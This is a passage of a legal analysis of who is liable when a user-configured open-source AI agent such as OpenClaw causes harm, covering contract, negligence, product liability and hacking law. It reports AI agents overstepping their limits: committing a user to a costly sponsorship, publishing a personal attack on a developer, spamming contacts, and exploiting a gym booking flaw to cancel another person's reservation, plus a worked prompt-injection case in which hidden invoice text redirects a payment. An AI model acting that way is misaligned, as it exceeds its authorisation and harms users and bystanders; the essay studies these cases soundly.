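# Who Bears Responsibility When a User-Configured Open-Source Agent Causes Harm

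## How a user-configured agent is put together and how law assigns blame

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions, such as sending messages, running commands or making payments. Some companies sell agents as finished services. Other agents come as open-source code, which anyone may download, read and change for free. The person who downloads such an agent, the user, chooses the AI model, installs add-ons and decides which accounts and files the agent may touch. If the agent later deletes somebody's files or pays the wrong supplier, the loss could fall on the user, the maintainers (the people or organisations that write, approve and release the code), the model provider, or the vendor of a security tool that should have stopped the action. If no legal rule moves the loss to someone else, it stays with whoever suffered it.

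Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general liability law for AI agents. Courts apply older rules on contracts, negligence, defective products and employers. The main change is the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet, and lawyers can only infer its effect on agents from its text.

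### OpenClaw and who runs it

The best-known agent of this kind is OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025. It spread in late January 2026 under the name Clawdbot. According to Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, it was then renamed twice within a week, to Moltbot after a trademark complaint from Anthropic and then to OpenClaw. By early February the project had more than 145,000 stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*; Li puts the March figure above 260,000. In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI. He wrote at the time that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay independent, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised continued support, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*.

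The foundation is now a US non-profit with full-time staff. In announcing it, OpenClaw listed OpenAI among the major donors and kept the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the code. Dave Morin chairs the foundation, according to AI Engineer, and ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) lists Vincent Koc as chief architect in late November. These formal roles may matter less than Peter Steinberger's authority over the project. According to the announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." Steinberger also leads a team inside OpenAI that works on shared product improvements. Because he works for a model provider that funds the foundation, a court might not see the maintainers and the model provider as independent of each other. These ties are also relevant to the EU's exemption for open-source software, which applies only outside a commercial activity.

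Public interest has fallen since its peak in March. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, is aimed largely at companies. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) describes shared sessions, role-based permissions, and stronger auditing. If companies adopt it, more of the people involved when something goes wrong will be employees and customers, and fewer will be hobbyists who have damaged only their own machines.

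### The parts and who controls them

IBM contrasts OpenClaw with agents whose provider controls the model, memory, tools, interface and security. Someone injured by such an agent has one obvious company to pursue. An OpenClaw installation combines the work of several suppliers, and often the user is the only person who chose that combination.

The central component is the framework, the open-source program that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory, schedules and permissions. OpenClaw's framework runs a process called the Gateway, normally on the user's own machine. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that the Gateway holds the settings, the passwords and the connections to chat apps such as WhatsApp. The maintainers control what the released code does, while the user controls the copy they run.

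The model does the planning. The user can connect to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, or download a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run them on their own computer. Either way, the provider shaped the model's behaviour in training. The provider of a hosted model can still change it, watch for misuse or cut off access, but a provider mostly loses that power once it releases the weights for download.

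Skills are add-ons, often written by strangers, that give the agent a new ability. Li cites a review that had found 341 malicious entries in ClawHub, OpenClaw's catalogue of skills, by February. OpenClaw tells users to treat skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them, and ClawHub shows the results of security scans before installation. Users need to be able to read code to follow this advice, but the foundation, in its announcement, celebrates the many people who had never written a line of code before OpenClaw. This gap could matter in a lawsuit, because how far a warning protects the person who gives it depends partly on whether its audience can follow it.

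A permission is a setting that lets the agent reach an account, file or tool, with or without asking first. For commands on the user's computer, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes. "Deny" blocks all commands, "allowlist" runs only those on an approved list, and "ask" checks with the user about any that are not on the list. "Auto" sends unlisted commands to a reviewer, which can approve them, refuse them or pass them to a human. "Full", the default, runs commands without ordinary prompts. The sandbox, which isolates commands from the rest of the machine, is off by default. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes the lack of prompts as intentional, on the assumption that one trusted person runs the agent.

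Other defaults are stricter. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and on most chat channels an unknown person who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. OpenClaw's *Security* calls these defaults "conservative", and they are conservative about who may give the agent orders. They do much less to limit what the agent can do once it has an order, or something the model mistakes for one.

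The agent also runs on a schedule, so it can act when nobody has just asked it to do anything. First setup creates a job named "Proactive check", which normally starts every 30 minutes. The user can edit or delete this job, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*.

Finally, the user may add a security tool, a separate product meant to limit, scan or block what the agent does. One example is NemoClaw, from the chip maker Nvidia. Nvidia's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw's starting policy, which limits the files and internet addresses the agent can reach. The policy allows GitHub and Telegram from the start, and the person running the agent decides on other addresses. NemoClaw also installs OpenClaw and Nvidia's own open models, so when a user takes the whole package, one company supplies the model and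 the security tool and also assembles the agent.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a self-employed translator installs OpenClaw at home and keeps the default settings. She connects a hosted model, gives the agent access to her mailbox and adds a skill, written by a stranger, that pays bills through a small command-line program. She also adds a standing instruction to the agent's half-hourly check to pay any supplier's invoice that falls due that week. One night an invoice arrives with hidden text that gives a thief's bank account as the new payment details, and the agent sends €4,000 there. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in a web page, message or file and wrongly obeys it as an instruction.

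1. The schedule starts the run. The maintainers chose the half-hour interval when they wrote the code. The translator chose the payment instruction at setup, and is now asleep.
2. The framework sends the model her instruction, the new emails and a list of available tools. She decided at setup that the mailbox would be within reach. The maintainers decided, again in the code, how to mark outside text as untrusted.
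3. The model returns an instruction to pay the new account. The thief made the decisive choice when writing the email. The provider's choices in training affected how readily the model follows planted text, and the translator picked this model over others.
4. The framework checks the reply against the permissions. Up to this point there is only text, and no money has moved. Under the default setting the command runs without a prompt. The maintainers chose that default while writing the code, and she accepted it at setup, perhaps without ever seeing it.
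5. The skill's program passes the payment to the bank. Its author had decided earlier whether to cap the amount or to require confirmation for a new recipient.

NemoClaw might not have helped. She would have had to approve the bank's address for the skill to work, and a rule about addresses would then allow wrong payments as well as right ones.

Only the thief made a choice about this particular payment. The thief is liable too, but victims of online fraud seldom find the person who stole from them. Everyone else made general choices days or months earlier, and small changes to the facts would shift the blame among them. If the translator had set the agent to ask for approval and then clicked "approve", she would have made the last choice. If a bug had made the framework ignore that setting, attention would turn to the maintainers.

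Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, offers a "Downstream Principle" for chains like this one, under which responsibility lies with whoever receives something and could have refused it. The model is responsible for its reply, the agent for acting on the reply, and a tool for allowing access, while the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility. Burgess proposes this theory of causes as a guide for law, but courts do not follow it. The maker of a car with faulty brakes cannot escape liability by arguing that the driver could have chosen not to drive it. Several people along a chain can be liable for the same loss, and Burgess also expects a single culprit to be the exception. The principle is useful as a prompt to ask who could have refused at each handover. For the translator's €4,000, the most important handover is the fourth, where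 the framework could have stopped but did not.

### Why nobody can sue the agent

Burgess's scheme gives duties to the agent itself, but a court could not enforce them because only a legal person can be a defendant. A legal person is a human being or a body, such as a company, to which the law has given that status. Li, an actuary summarising the law for insurers, writes that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes their acts to their owners. Li is right about agents' legal status, but owners are not the only ones who may be held responsible. There is also a practical reason to deny agents that status, since an agent owns nothing and nobody could collect on a judgment against it. A legislature could create such a status and require a fund or insurance to go with it. Burgess imagines agents that the law treats first as artefacts, then as minors, and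 only later as responsible individuals.

The word "agent" causes some confusion because in law it means a person with authority to act for another, such as an estate agent. Li cites a California case in which job applicants accuse Workday, a maker of hiring software, of discrimination. The alleged agent was the company, although Li describes the court as treating the AI system as the employer's agent. The 2024 ruling allowed the case to go ahead but did not find Workday liable.

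### Four routes to compensation

An injured person therefore needs a human or corporate defendant and a legal reason why that defendant should pay.

Contract is the simplest basis for liability. If a translator promised a client a text by Friday and her agent erases the draft on Thursday, the client can claim for the broken promise, usually without proving that the translator was careless. But a contract binds only the people who made it, so a stranger whose files the agent deleted has no claim under it.

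Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and a person can be liable even to strangers. Suppose a choir's treasurer lets an agent tidy a shared drive, gives it the power to delete files and keeps no backup. If the agent erases the singers' recordings, the singers would have to show that the treasurer owed them a duty of care, that a careful person would have kept a backup or required confirmation before deletion, and that this would have saved the recordings. The same test applies to a maintainer or a model provider, but what counts as reasonable care is different for them.

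Strict liability applies even when nobody was careless, and its most important form here is liability for defective products. Suppose a company sells an agent that controls a home's heating, and a bug makes it ignore the minimum temperature. The heating goes off in January and a pipe bursts. The homeowner must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Under EU law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. US product liability is mostly state law, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

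The last route is liability for someone else's acts. For example, a travel agency employee might carelessly connect a software agent to the customer files, and the agent might email passport scans to the wrong people. The customers can claim from the agency even if its managers did nothing wrong, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The wrongdoer here is the employee, and it is harder to say whether a court might treat the software as if it were the employee.

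Liability determines who compensates whom, while regulation sets duties that apply whether or not anyone has been hurt. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for those who build, supply and use AI systems, and an authority can fine a company that ignores them. The fine goes to public funds, so an injured person still has to bring a claim, though the breach may help prove it. Moral blame is separate from both. A developer may owe money for a defect even if they deserve thanks for giving away good code. A user who ignored every warning may deserve blame but owe nothing because nobody happened to lose anything.

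### Who was harmed and what was lost

The available legal claims depend first on who was harmed. A user harmed by their own agent may have contracts with the model provider or the security vendor, but is bound by their terms, and the user's own carelessness can reduce or defeat a claim. A bystander, someone harmed by the agent who neither runs it nor supplies any part of it, usually has no contract to rely on and has not accepted any licence terms. Businesses can sue in contract and negligence, but the Product Liability Directive gives a right to compensation only to natural persons (human beings).

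The kind of loss matters just as much.

| What was lost | Does the text of the Product Liability Directive compensate it? | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Life or health | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm | Negligence; strict product liability in the US |
| Property | Yes, but not the defective product itself or property used exclusively for work | Negligence; strict product liability in the US |
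| Data | Yes, for destroyed or corrupted data not used for professional purposes | Contract; negligence, though US courts disagree on whether data is property |
| Money alone | No | Contract; negligence in some countries and situations |
| Reputation | No | Defamation, if a false statement reached other people |
| Privacy | Not by itself | Data protection law in the EU; a patchwork of state and federal rules in the US |

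The rules in the row on money will probably decide many disputes about agents. Lawyers use the term "pure economic loss" for lost money that does not result from injury or from damage to property or data. Courts have long been wary of compensating it, partly because one mistake can cause small losses for a very large number of people. American courts generally refuse to do so in negligence and product claims, with exceptions. European law varies by country, with French law fairly open to such claims and German law much less so.

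The translator's €4,000 is pure economic loss, so she could not recover it under the Directive even if she proved that the framework was defective. She would have to sue in contract or negligence instead. If the agent had wiped her laptop, the Directive's text would cover the loss of her family photographs but not her clients' manuscripts. If she could restore the photographs from a backup for free, there might be no loss to compensate.

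## When the user answers for what the agent did

A user can be liable for an agent's act through attribution, where the law treats the act as the user's own, or through negligence, where the user was careless in setting up or supervising the agent. Suppose the translator's agent orders a €900 printer she does not want and also deletes a colleague's files from a shared drive. The shop would rely on attribution and argue that an order from her account is her order, however careful she was, while the colleague would have to show that the translator was careless.

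Courts have decided very little about AI agents on either ground. Lawyers mostly reason from older cases about employees, machines and even animals.

### Deals struck by the agent

People who act for others bind them through authority. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, sets out the American rules. Suppose a gallery owner tells an assistant to sell one painting. The assistant has actual authority to sell it, so the sale binds the owner. If the owner also leaves the assistant alone at the till, customers may reasonably believe that the assistant can sell the other paintings too. This is apparent authority, and it binds the owner even if the owner had privately forbidden those sales. An owner who learns of an unauthorised sale and keeps the money may also have ratified it, meaning approved it afterwards.

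An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because agency requires consent from both sides and software cannot consent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, a user whose program malfunctions unexpectedly is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

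Frankfurt Kurnit nevertheless expects courts to borrow concepts from agency law. A permission setting could be evidence of express authority. A user who has let the agent book train tickets every week for months may have given it implied authority to book the next ticket.

Contract law also has its own rules for machines. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no human looked at the terms. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in a 2012 case about an airline's booking system, holding that a declaration comes from the person using the system, not the system itself. A user therefore cannot escape a contract merely because a machine made it. But these rules developed around ordering systems that follow fixed instructions and do not settle what happens when an agent goes beyond what its user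 asked for.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent contacted people connected to the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

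The agent probably had no actual authority, because a request to arrange meetings is not permission to spend 24,000 francs. Apparent authority is harder to rule out. It has to come from something the principal did, so an agent cannot create it by claiming to have it. But if Heyneman had connected the agent to his own email account, the organisers would have received messages in his name. If they believed they were writing to Heyneman himself, a court might not need to consider authority at all, because contract law generally holds people to what their messages would reasonably mean to the recipient. If they knew that software was negotiating, they had more reason to check before relying on such a large promise. A user may therefore have a better chance of escaping a deal when the agent identifies itself as an AI.

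Heyneman does not seem to have ratified the sponsorship, since he refused to pay for it. The €4,000 looks more like a new, smaller bargain. The organisers got it without going to court because they controlled something he wanted.

A spending limit would not necessarily have prevented this. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a Roman rule for deals made by slaves, who had no legal personality. A master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but if he had entrusted a fund to the slave, he was liable for other deals made in managing it only up to the fund's value. No modern rule automatically limits a user's liability for an agent's promise to the balance on a prepaid card. A card with €200 on it limits what the agent can pay, but the Davos agent had only made a promise.

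### What a careful user would do

The colleague's claim depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the user's position, and courts have hardly ever decided this for an agent someone runs at home.

One common way to think about reasonable care is a formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose an agent that pays bills has a 1 in 200 chance each year of sending €4,000 to the wrong account, which is an expected loss of €20 a year. If the agent makes a dozen payments a year, approving each one takes a few minutes and is clearly worth it. Approving all of the thousands of commands that the agent runs would take time worth far more than €20. It also might not work, since, as Yao acknowledges,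 people may get used to confirmation requests and stop paying attention to them. Judges rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but it suggests that a careful user should require approval for payments, deletions and messages to strangers, and can let the agent do much of the rest alone.

Official advice is stricter. After the Australian gym incident described below, the country's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. It also advised against giving agents broad access and recommended that a human review and approve what they do, especially when they deal with other people or outside services. A claimant could use this advice to show that the danger was known and the precautions were simple, although the advice is not law and a court need not treat every departure from it as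 negligence.

A user who lets strangers' emails reach the agent should also consider how readily the model follows instructions planted in them, and picking a weak model to save a few euros a month could be careless. Nobody can watch an agent that runs every half hour through the night, but the user can limit what it does unwatched. Once something has gone wrong, the user knows more about the risk, and keeping the same settings is much harder to defend.

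Inexperience does not help hobbyists much, because the standard of care is objective. Doing one's best is not enough if a reasonable person would have done better. Someone who cannot understand the settings might still be careless for connecting the agent to a shared drive at all. In American courts, special knowledge can raise the standard, so a software engineer who runs an agent at home may have to take more care than a retired teacher would.

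A business will usually have to do more than either of them, because it puts more of other people's interests at risk and can afford testing and staff. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, whether it tested the agent before using it, how it monitored the results and how it responded to incidents. The firm also warns that conduct that looks reasonable today may look negligent once better practices become normal. In the EU, some business users have separate duties as "deployers" under the AI Act.

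Warnings complicate the question of whether hobbyists are responsible. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, installed OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 to send him a news digest every morning. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), Boyd then gave it access to iMessage, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. In a response reported in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), Steinberger said that OpenClaw was not finished, that the main security breaches came from users who had not read its guidelines, and that the project was for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing".

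Boyd was presumably one of those people, so a warning of this kind would count against him if he sued the maintainers. It would not count against his wife or his contacts, who had not chosen to use the agent. They would have difficulty claiming, though, because negligence law compensates for damage, and a few hundred unwanted messages are mostly an annoyance. They would also need to know why the agent sent the messages. If Boyd had chosen a reckless setting, the fault might be his, but if a bug made the agent repeat itself, he might have acted as a careful person would. The answer could be different for a shop whose agent sent 500 advertisements to its customers, since separate laws on unsolicited marketing might apply.

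### California's ban on blaming the AI

A user might try to avoid both grounds by arguing that the AI acted independently. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot gave a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about a discount. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis for California lawmakers, recounts that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

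California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute, usually known by its bill number, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant, with no exception for private individuals or free software. A hobbyist running OpenClaw has used AI and may have modified it, and OpenClaw's maintainers have developed at least part of the system.

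The ban still lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and point to the fault of other people. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill's final version, records an objection from the technology industry group TechNet that the bill risked creating strict liability. The final text addresses much of this objection by expressly preserving the other defences. Claimants must still prove every element of their case, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted of an earlier version.

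Suppose a Californian's agent deletes a neighbour's photographs from a shared folder. The user cannot defend herself by saying that the agent did it, not her. But she can dispute causation by arguing that the neighbour had already deleted the photographs himself. She can argue that no careful person would have expected a request to rename some files to end in deletion. Or she can blame someone else by arguing that she had switched on approval prompts and a bug made the framework ignore them.

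The second of these arguments is awkward because, in practice, "nobody could have predicted what the AI would do" is close to "the AI did it on its own". The California Legislature's analysis describes the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably as one the bill was meant to shut out, but the enacted text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A court would probably follow the text. It might then ask whether the general kind of harm, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, was foreseeable, rather than whether anyone could have predicted the exact commands. Foreseeability would then be a weak defence for many users, because stories about agents deleting and sending things are now common.

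AB 316 may matter less than the attention to it suggests. According to the same analysis, nobody had yet tested the autonomy defence in court. For users, the law mostly confirms that a claim will depend on what they did.

### Yao's comparison with contractors and employees

Yiheng Yao, of Stanford University, offers a more detailed way to decide which acts a user should answer for. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together, in which each person's plan fits with the other's and each adjusts as the other acts. Yao accepts that software does not share plans in this sense, but users often treat it as if it did. The legal question is then where the agent departed from the task the user authorised. The answer depends on the type of interaction, and Yao compares each type except simple tool use to an interaction between people.

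| Interaction | Example | Human comparison | Liability under Yao's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user controls each step of a tool | Ordinary text editing | None needed | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings |
| The agent chooses how to carry out a general instruction | The Davos sponsorship | Independent contractor | Often the developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the method |
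| The user acts on the AI's advice | Lawyers who filed court cases invented by ChatGPT | Professional relying on a consultant | Depends on whether the system made its uncertainty clear |
| The agent drifts to a goal nobody gave it | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | Employee on a "frolic" | The developer, under strict product liability |

One incident can contain several types, so Yao classifies the harmful step rather than the whole incident. A court would look at the log, a timestamped record of instructions, commands and approvals, and ask four questions.

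1. Did a human set a general goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? Yao includes steps that are irreversible, affect other people, have legal consequences or fall outside the user's ordinary environment.

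If the harmful step was a means to a goal a human set, the contractor comparison applies even if the user never authorised that step. If it was not, the agent was pursuing something else and the frolic comparison applies. A high-risk step creates a duty to ask for confirmation, but does not by itself change which comparison applies.

The contractor comparison depends on who controls the work. If a roofer carelessly drops a slate on a neighbour's car, the roofing company that employs the roofer pays, because it controls how the roofer works. The homeowner who hired the company normally does not pay, because the company decides how to do the work. Yao argues that someone who tells an agent to "arrange a speaking slot" is like the homeowner, because they chose the result but not the contacts, the messages or the terms.

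"Frolic" is an old legal term for an employee's substantial departure from the job. If a delivery driver takes the van to visit a friend in another city and hits a cyclist there, the employer may not be liable for the driver's carelessness. Yao applies this idea to an agent that replaces the user's goal with another. The user is then no longer responsible for the agent, and the developer is responsible for a design that let the goal change.

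### Why the contractor comparison lets users off too easily

The homeowner can avoid liability partly because the neighbour can sue the roofing company, which has assets and probably insurance. An AI agent has neither, so Yao places liability on the developer or deployer who gave the agent its powers without adequate limits. This works reasonably well for a finished service, where one company chose the tools and the limits. But a person who runs OpenClaw has chosen the model, the skills and the permissions, and so has in effect deployed the agent. Under Yao's approach, much of the liability would then fall on the user.

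Under the control test, the right to control the work also counts, even if no one uses it. A company that never checks what its drivers do is still their employer. OpenClaw's user can require approval for commands, remove tools and stop a task halfway through. By that measure, the agent resembles an employee more than an independent contractor, and the user would answer for it as an employer does.

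Protecting users who give only a general goal would also create a bad incentive, because vague instructions would become safer for the user than precise ones. A person who writes "get me into that class, whatever it takes" has controlled less of the method than one who writes a page of careful rules. Yao partly answers this by assigning some of the blame to users who knowingly put an agent into an autonomous mode or grant it blanket authority. But many users never knowingly make that choice, because they leave OpenClaw's permissive default in place.

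The comparison works better if it includes the exceptions courts have made for human contractors. A client can be liable for carelessly choosing an incompetent contractor and, for some especially dangerous work, even after choosing well. For agents, the first exception would cover users who install a skill from a stranger without checking it. The second might cover an agent with access to a company's payment system. With these exceptions, the results come much closer to those of ordinary negligence.

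The frolic comparison has a different weakness. A driver on a frolic is acting for personal reasons and can be sued, but software has no personal interests to pursue. The comparison may also conflict with California's AB 316. A user who says that the agent was on a frolic of its own comes very close to arguing that "the AI autonomously caused the harm", a defense the statute bars. The user could reply that the argument is about the limits of the task, not autonomy, and no court has decided which description is right. Yao presents the framework as a proposal for US law that nobody has yet tested against actual judgments.

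### The agent as a tool or an animal

The rival view is that whoever runs an agent should answer for it as they would for a tool or an animal, but these two comparisons lead to different results. The tool comparison makes it easy to attribute the agent's acts to the user, since someone who posts a letter with the help of a printer has still posted the letter. It does not make the user liable for every accident. If the head of a hammer flies off and injures a passer-by, the person holding the hammer is generally liable in negligence only if a careful person would have noticed that the head was loose.

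Animals are closer to agents because they can do things nobody told them to do. Mukherjee and Chang note that the injured person sues the owner or keeper, since the animal cannot be a defendant. American common law makes the owner of an ordinary pet strictly liable if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the animal was unusually dangerous, although many states have stricter rules for dog bites. French law goes further and makes an animal's owner or user liable without fault. It also makes people strictly liable for harm caused by things in their custody. That general rule could apply to a user who controls an agent, but lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a thing.

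One idea from the American rule for pets also makes sense for agents. A user may have had no reason to expect an agent's first strange act, but after seeing it, the user knows what the agent can do. Negligence law can account for this without a special rule, because a known danger requires more care.

American courts seem unlikely to begin by holding users strictly liable. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that, under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability even on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. It would be odd to impose it on households first. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that existing tort law can deal with AI agents with limited changes. The paper also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from people exposed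 to one without knowing it, such as some hospital patients. This distinction supports treating a bystander more generously than a user who loses their own money. None of this settles whether legislators should adopt strict liability.

Under current law, the best guides are the tool comparison for attribution and negligence for most accidental harm. Yao's four questions still help work out what the user could have prevented, even if a court does not accept that the agent was a contractor.

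### The post about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which appeared to be running on OpenClaw, submitted a request to add a small performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the request. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that the task was open only to human contributors. According to Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. The post accused him of prejudice and discrimination, and the agent had searched the internet for personal information to use in it.

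In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but a US court might disagree. Defamation requires a false statement of fact about someone, communicated to other people. Calling a person prejudiced is often an opinion, especially when readers can see what it is based on, which here was Shambaugh's closing of a request from an AI. He would have a much stronger case if the post had invented a fact, such as that he took money to reject contributions.

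Shambaugh would also need to show fault. A private person in the US generally has to prove at least negligence about whether the statement was true. Yao relates that the operator, who eventually came forward, had reportedly given the agent broad freedom to find bugs, respond on GitHub and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post before publication. Letting software publish unreviewed claims about named people looks careless. But if a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure in this dispute, he would have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. An operator who had never read the post could not have known it contained anything false. Shambaugh's best argument would then be that running such a system at all was reckless, and that argument would be much stronger if the agent had attacked someone before.

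The operator is more likely to be liable after learning about the post. Someone who controls a blog and deliberately leaves up a statement they know is defamatory can be liable for that choice, and it then matters little whether a person or an agent wrote it.

Under Yao's proposal, the operator's lawful goal fits the contractor comparison, but the agent moved towards drift when it turned a rejected contribution into a personal attack. Yao would consider how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs, but might place the main liability on a developer or deployer whose system allowed publication without review. In a user-configured setup, the operator may be that deployer. Whoever set up the blog and let the agent post on it could most easily have required a review.

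### The gym booking and the law on hacking

The gym incident raises a different issue because the possible wrong is a crime. An Australian known only as Andrew asked OpenClaw to book gym classes. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* quotes the Australian broadcaster ABC's account, in which the agent soon reported that it could book classes several weeks ahead, well beyond the normal limit. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation and tested this by removing the person in first place. Alarmed, Andrew asked it to undo the change, but it could not.

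The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes this as Australia's first known autonomous cyberattack and stresses that nobody asked the agent to break in. That is true, but when Andrew asked about the waitlist, he already knew the agent had got around one of the gym's limits.

Computer-misuse laws generally punish people who intentionally get into a system without permission. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional access without right when someone gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. A user who tells an agent to break into an account has the necessary intent, and the agent is the means. If the user asks for a gym class and the agent breaks into a system to get it,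 the user may have no such intent, and the software is not a person whose intent could count. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, several US law firms have pointed out that no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

An American appeals court has considered who "accesses" a website when an agent uses it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, and sued when Perplexity did not. In March 2026 a trial court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. It reasoned that Comet had the customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's.

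On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the statute is about access by a person, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's. On these facts, the user was accessing Amazon with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed it. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It added that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

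This was the first federal appeals decision on how the Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

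The decision is narrow. It concerned only a temporary order, and Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. The court also allowed that the result might differ if a company had more control over its agent. For OpenClaw, the reasoning seems to place responsibility even more clearly on the user, because the framework normally runs on the user's own machine and the maintainers have no server directing it.

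Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) concludes in its headline that the agent cannot violate hacking law but its user might. A user who accesses a computer through an agent commits a crime only if the access is intentional and unauthorised. Amazon's customers had their own accounts, and the court thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted to expose them to prosecution for using the assistant. The court also noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

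Suppose the gym had been in California. When Andrew first asked for a class, he did not appear to intend to get around the system's limits, so a prosecutor would have a weak case. His question about the waitlist is more difficult, because a prosecutor could argue that by then he knew how the agent worked and was inviting it to do the same again. Andrew could answer that he only asked what was possible and that he tried to reverse the result. That is a good defense to a charge that requires intent but a weaker one to a negligence claim, since a careful person who had just seen the agent exploit one flaw would have told it to stop and ask before touching anyone else's booking.

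To succeed in a civil claim under the Act, the gym would also have to show that the access was unauthorised, even though its own system had accepted a cancellation from an ordinary customer without checking whose booking it was. It would need losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Staff time spent investigating and repairing the system might count towards that sum, but a place on a waitlist would add almost nothing. The person who lost the place would have even less to claim. The gym would probably find it simpler to cancel Andrew's membership than to sue.

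## When an agent counts as a defective product

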